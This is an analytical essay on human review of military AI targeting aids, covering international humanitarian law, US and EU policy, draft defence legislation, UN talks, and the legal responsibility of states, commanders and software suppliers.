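In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automatic suspensions and closures of drivers' accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case, says the process involved no human intervention. Uber told Sterling (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal.

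### What carries over to armed forces

None of this binds a military choosing targets. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and what member states do under the common foreign and security policy. It protects only personal data, so it does not cover targets such as a workshop or a bridge. The United States, Israel and Iran are not EU members. A military also cannot give a suspected fighter the right to comment before an air strike.

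But the courts had to solve the same problem of evidence, and several of their tests need little translation.

*Authority and competence.* An officer who needs a superior's permission to refuse a target, but not to approve one, lacks full authority to decide. Competence means being able to read the evidence in question, which rank does not guarantee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related condition called tracing, which requires that a system's actions be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who is responsible on paper but can do neither does not meet this condition.

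The Amsterdam court looked for cases in which the review had changed the outcome and found none. A military could likewise be asked for examples of strikes that reviewers refused, postponed or altered, with the reasons they gave at the time.

*Information from outside the software.* The interview counted because it could have produced information that the fraud program did not have. In targeting, a call to the nearest unit or a fresh look at the yard could do the same. A reviewer who consults only what the recommender selected can confirm little more than that the recommender is consistent. The ICRC recommends designing aids so that users can check an output against another source.

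The SCHUFA test is less useful for judging reviewers. Teams A and B each approved 95.5 percent of the software's proposals, so the software played a determining role for both, although only Team A demonstrably noticed faults. A high rate of agreement does help a court find where the real decision was made. If nearly every proposal goes ahead, the people who set the software's threshold and chose its data have a large part in deciding each strike, and they usually have the information that the approving officer lacks.

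### Can human review make a bad system acceptable?

Green's main objection goes beyond token reviews. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. He argues that most research suggests people cannot do the job these policies assign them. He also argues that by assuming people can do it, the policies make flawed systems seem more legitimate than they are and shift the blame for failures from those who bought the system to those who operate it.

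In his clearest example, Detroit police arrested a man on a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not made the decision to give themselves such a tool.

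Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. They would test this first with laypeople and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would leave the decision to people alone.

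Langer and colleagues accept Green's evidence and treat it as a reason to test oversight. They suggest combining checklists with experiments on whether overseers detect bad outputs. They concede that these experiments are expensive, that the results may not transfer from one setting to another, and that the experiments may need repeating after each software update or change of staff. Green does not really disagree, since he calls whether oversight can be improved an open empirical question.

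*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm, and notes that an organisation can spread it over several people and levels. Oversight then doesn't depend on one tired operator catching everything. If four reviewers each catch 25 percent of faults independently, together they catch 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent. But the gain depends on the reviewers being independent. If an analyst, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander all read the same summary, they may all miss the same faults and together catch little more than one of them would alone.

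Green is writing about courts, police and welfare offices, where a legislature might choose to automate a decision completely. In war, AP I places its duties on those who plan and decide on attacks, so an army whose officers cannot review an aid's output is not allowed to solve the problem by removing the officers. It has to improve the aid, slow it down or stop using it. Defenders of targeting aids can also point out that people bombed an embassy in Belgrade and a crowd at Kunduz without them. It is fair to ask for that comparison, but making it requires measurements that militaries have not published.

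Public approval is the hardest part of Green's proposal to apply to weapons. But a parliamentary committee could see how many planted faults reviewers caught, and how many sound targets they rejected, without learning any target's name.

These replies deal better with Green's first flaw than with his second. Even if reviewers caught every wrong name on a list like Lavender's, that would not settle whether an army should track the people on it to their family homes and bomb them there at night, though it would make the practice easier to defend. The people who designed the programme make that choice, and the officers who check the names have no say in it, so even a complete record of the review would not include the designers' reasons.

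## Who must provide this information under present rules

No treaty lists what a targeting screen must show the officer who approves a strike. Article 57 obliges the attacker to verify targets and minimise civilian harm, so a state must give its officers the information they need to do this, as far as feasible. But the state decides what they need. An army whose software shows neither an error rate nor the date of the last observation may not break any rule until it attacks the wrong building, and often nobody outside the army asks what the screen shows before then.

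### Weapons reviews and legal advisers

Under Article 36 of AP I, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention software, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers decision aids.

The argument against requiring weapons reviews for targeting aids is that an aid cannot injure anyone by itself. If everything that informs an attack needed a review, reviewers would have to examine maps and weather forecasts too. But "means or method" is wider than "weapon", and a program that nominates hundreds of targets a day changes how an army fights, even if people carry out the attacks. It would also be odd to review an image model that steers a missile but not the same model when it proposes a target that an officer has 43 seconds to approve. CSIS's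 *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. States could instead draw a narrower boundary and review any aid that proposes targets or weapons, or estimates civilian harm, which would still exclude maps and weather forecasts.

Even a thorough review may not help the officer, because Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish the findings or share them with the people who use the system. Reviewers might find that an image model works well in open desert and poorly in towns, and the finding might stay in a ministry's files. They could instead approve the model on condition that the screen warns the officer whenever a target is in a town. Tests and simulations also give reviewers only a partial picture of how an AI system behaves, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one war may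 be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary", and the ICRC's list of customary rules contains the same duty. Neither entitles the adviser to see the evidence. A state can meet the treaty's requirement even if the lawyer receives only the words "Naval base building". The article is more useful before a war, because advisers must also advise on instructing the armed forces in the law. That gives them a reason to ask what staff will learn about the software's errors.

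### Promises of understanding and judgment

Government policies go further than the treaty on what users should understand. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, counted 54 states that had endorsed it. Britain's defence ministry published its principles in 2022 as *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and NATO adopted its own in a 2021 strategy. The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

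| Text | Operative words | Does it cover decision aids? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Personnel should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" | Yes | Not legally binding |
| British policy | Systems and outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Yes | Ministry policy |
| NATO strategy | AI will be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Yes | Political commitment |
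| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Only as part of a weapon system | Binding within the Pentagon |

Three of these four passages depend on the word "appropriate", so an officer cannot tell from them whether a bare score of 87 is enough. West cites an American paper from 2018 that defends the vagueness on the ground that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is true, since a crew facing an incoming missile has less time to read than a planner with a week. But the vague wording leaves whoever writes the software's specification to decide whether a bare score is enough.

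The British wording is the most useful for displays because it covers outputs as well as systems, and the policy also requires designers to build in ways to understand them. The Political Declaration also asks states to make their data sources and design methods "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", which would help an engineer in the ministry more than the officer on duty. The Declaration's future is also doubtful, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States has suspended its work on it.

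Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. It applies to weapon systems, including some that cue targets for a human operator. But Maven does not fire weapons, and the lawmakers who want to extend the directive to planning software evidently assume that it does not currently cover platforms like Maven.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether it did. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. This could be read to include a measured error rate, but the memorandum does not mention what the person approving a strike should see. It also makes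 commanders accountable, but the obligations listed in that clause concern the civil liberties and privacy of Americans and do not mention foreign civilians near a target.

An audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not finished nearly half of its plan for responsible AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 percent understaffed.

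The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets much more detailed rules but exempts military systems. It requires high-risk civilian systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to keep logs and to come with information on their accuracy. Their design must also help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppliers will therefore have to give accuracy figures to a recruiter but not to a targeting officer. The Act excludes these systems because national security remains the responsibility of the member states, so each state could adopt the same requirements for its own forces.

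### Two drafts of the American defence bill

The clearest attempt to regulate recommenders is in the House version of the 2027 defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon update its policies on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. The new policies would have to set requirements, including for testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a passage that names target development and "weaponeering", the choice of weapon for a target.

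Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He thinks a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because many people with different expertise take part, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft is more specific. It would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic and to give their controllers adequate monitoring data (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses and, under a separate section, assess whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills.

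Both drafts would help an investigator more than the officer on duty. A system can record the full logic behind a target without showing any of it to the person who approves the strike. The Pentagon could fix this under the House draft by interpreting "human involvement" to include what that person sees, but the draft doesn't require it to. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) lists systems that recommend targets "without meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment" among the risks of military AI. Neither committee's draft had become law by early December 2026.

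### International talks

Diplomats have spent far more time on autonomous weapons than on decision aids. An expert group has discussed them in Geneva since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the convention's review conference committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome. The outcome left open whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

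Rules that cover only autonomous weapons would do little to help an officer who approves targets proposed by Maven. They could even make the problem worse, because an army could avoid them by adding a person who clicks "approve", just as a company might avoid European privacy rules by using token reviewers.

Decision aids have come up mainly at the UN General Assembly. Its first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies throughout a system's life cycle, including design. A second, in December 2025, called for informal exchanges among states and passed by 167 votes to five. Israel and the United States voted against it and Iran abstained, so none of the three states in the Iran war supported it.

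The exchanges took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices and lists AI in targeting among the subjects. Most participating states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to all members. Just Security expected broad support for one but doubted that it would start soon. Russia insisted that any new forum decide by consensus, which would let a single state block the result.

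The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands began in 2023, have lost some support. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states at the February 2026 meeting in Spain signed its recommendations that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

Blanchard and Bruun see three ways for states to deal with decision aids internationally: add them to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no special arrangement. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, so the choice depends on what states are willing to support. Adding decision aids to the Geneva talks looks the least promising, because states there took ten years to agree on a definition, and a definition of decision aids would have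 to separate software that proposes targets from ordinary maps and databases.

### Who answers when the display misleads?

Suppose a re-check of the target data fails to load the latest images, but the screen still shows "No inconsistencies found". A commander relies on this message and approves a strike that kills a family.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. Article 91 of AP I makes it responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". Nobody has to prove that a particular officer was guilty. The state cannot excuse itself by blaming software it chose to rely on, although it may argue that it could not feasibly have detected the fault. In practice, most victims of air strikes have no court in which to sue, although the families from Chora could sue the Netherlands in The Hague.

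The commander will probably escape criminal liability. Under AP I, an attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it is wilful, which the judges in the Galić case took to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who sincerely believed a false message has a strong defence. A superior can also be guilty under the Statute for failing to prevent crimes that he or she should have known about, but only if subordinates committed a crime. If the subordinates were all honestly mistaken, there may have been no crime.

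A commander who has seen the words "27 percent of this list are members" can no longer claim not to have known this, so officers who worry about prosecution may prefer a screen that omits the figure. Someone who sees a 10 percent error rate and authorises strikes on the whole list knows that some of the targets are wrong, even if each strike looks defensible on its own. However, the Rome Statute does not specify whether knowledge about a whole list counts as knowledge about each person on it.

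West argues that state and command responsibility are enough to keep military AI accountable. She thinks the remaining task is to define what commanders need before they can rely on a system, and she names predictability, training and discipline. Her argument is convincing for the state but less so for individuals, because the doctrine of command responsibility works badly when several people each made a small, honest mistake. Military disciplinary charges, such as dereliction of duty, can fill part of this gap.

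The *supplier* has the least legal exposure. AP I binds states, not companies. The Rome Statute punishes an accomplice who assists a crime for the purpose of facilitating it, and an engineer who wrote a careless status message had no such purpose.

American civil law also protects suppliers. *Boyle v. United Technologies* concerned a marine who drowned after his helicopter crashed. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product conformed to them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a software company a reason to disclose what its product fails to check, but it may not matter much when the victims are foreign. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian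 airliner, relatives of the dead passengers sued the government and the makers of the ship's combat system. An appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, holding that the government's wartime exception also covered the manufacturers.

### The supplier's part in the screen

Palantir responded to the Minab reports by saying that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in them. This reflects a broader position that the military should answer for the result because it owns the data and makes the decision. The position has considerable merit, since a company may not be allowed to see the classified data after delivery, and few people would want a contractor to choose targets or veto strikes.

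The American government also insists on keeping control of military AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang writes that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. NSPM-11 also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

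But the supplier usually designs the screen, whoever owns the data. Its designers decide whether a date appears beside a label, what an empty field means and which option comes first. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI can operate in line with international law. His institute is drafting voluntary guidelines for the industry.

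A military customer may also be unable to tell what information is missing. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the US Army, so the military has less reason to build its own technical knowledge.

The fairest division of responsibility would depend on what each side knows and can change. The supplier knows that its re-check covers, say, three of five databases, so it should show that on screen. The military knows that one of the three contains ten-year-old entries, so it should supply their dates. If the supplier proposes a warning and a general has it removed, the responsibility passes to the military. The approval clause in NSPM-11 supports this division, because a government that must approve every material change can hardly claim that it did not know what the software displayed.

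### Disclosure duties, contracts, training or no new rule

*Binding duties* would be the hardest for an army to ignore. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they adopt rules requiring, among other things, explainability and traceability. States that are winning with such systems will not agree to that, and a ban would also give up whatever protection a good aid offers. A national law requiring disclosure to the approving officer is more realistic. Legislators would have to require information that stays relevant as software changes, such as the date when someone last observed the target. Bill Bender, a retired American general who favours oversight by Congress, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictions would be hard to loosen in time as the technology improves.

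*Procurement conditions* could work much sooner, because an army can withhold payment from a supplier whose screen omits information the contract requires. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, recommends that states check auditability and incident reporting before they sign, and warns that buying the software can make them dependent on its supplier. Good terms might spread, since NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 and a supplier can offer a feature built for one customer to another at little cost. But contracts are often secret, victims cannot enforce them, and a buyer in a hurry can waive any condition. A small state may also have little power to negotiate.

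*Training and certification* already have official support. The Political Declaration calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias, and NSPM-11 orders a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of AI. But training cannot supply a missing fact, so an officer who has learned to distrust old data still needs to see its date. Certification could require realistic tests with the intended users, but it goes out of date whenever the supplier updates the software. The House draft therefore asks for rapid revalidation. The Senate draft would assign testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

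The argument against a new rule is that Article 57 already requires everything feasible, which is more demanding than any list of fields. A list might even lower the standard if armies treated whatever it left out as optional. This is a serious argument about the content of the law, though a statute could answer it by stating that the list is a minimum. The argument also doesn't address timing. Under the general duty, the Dutch state learned what it should have been able to explain about the compound in Chora only 15 years after the bombing. With a contract clause or a regulation, a developer can know what to build before anyone uses the software in a war.
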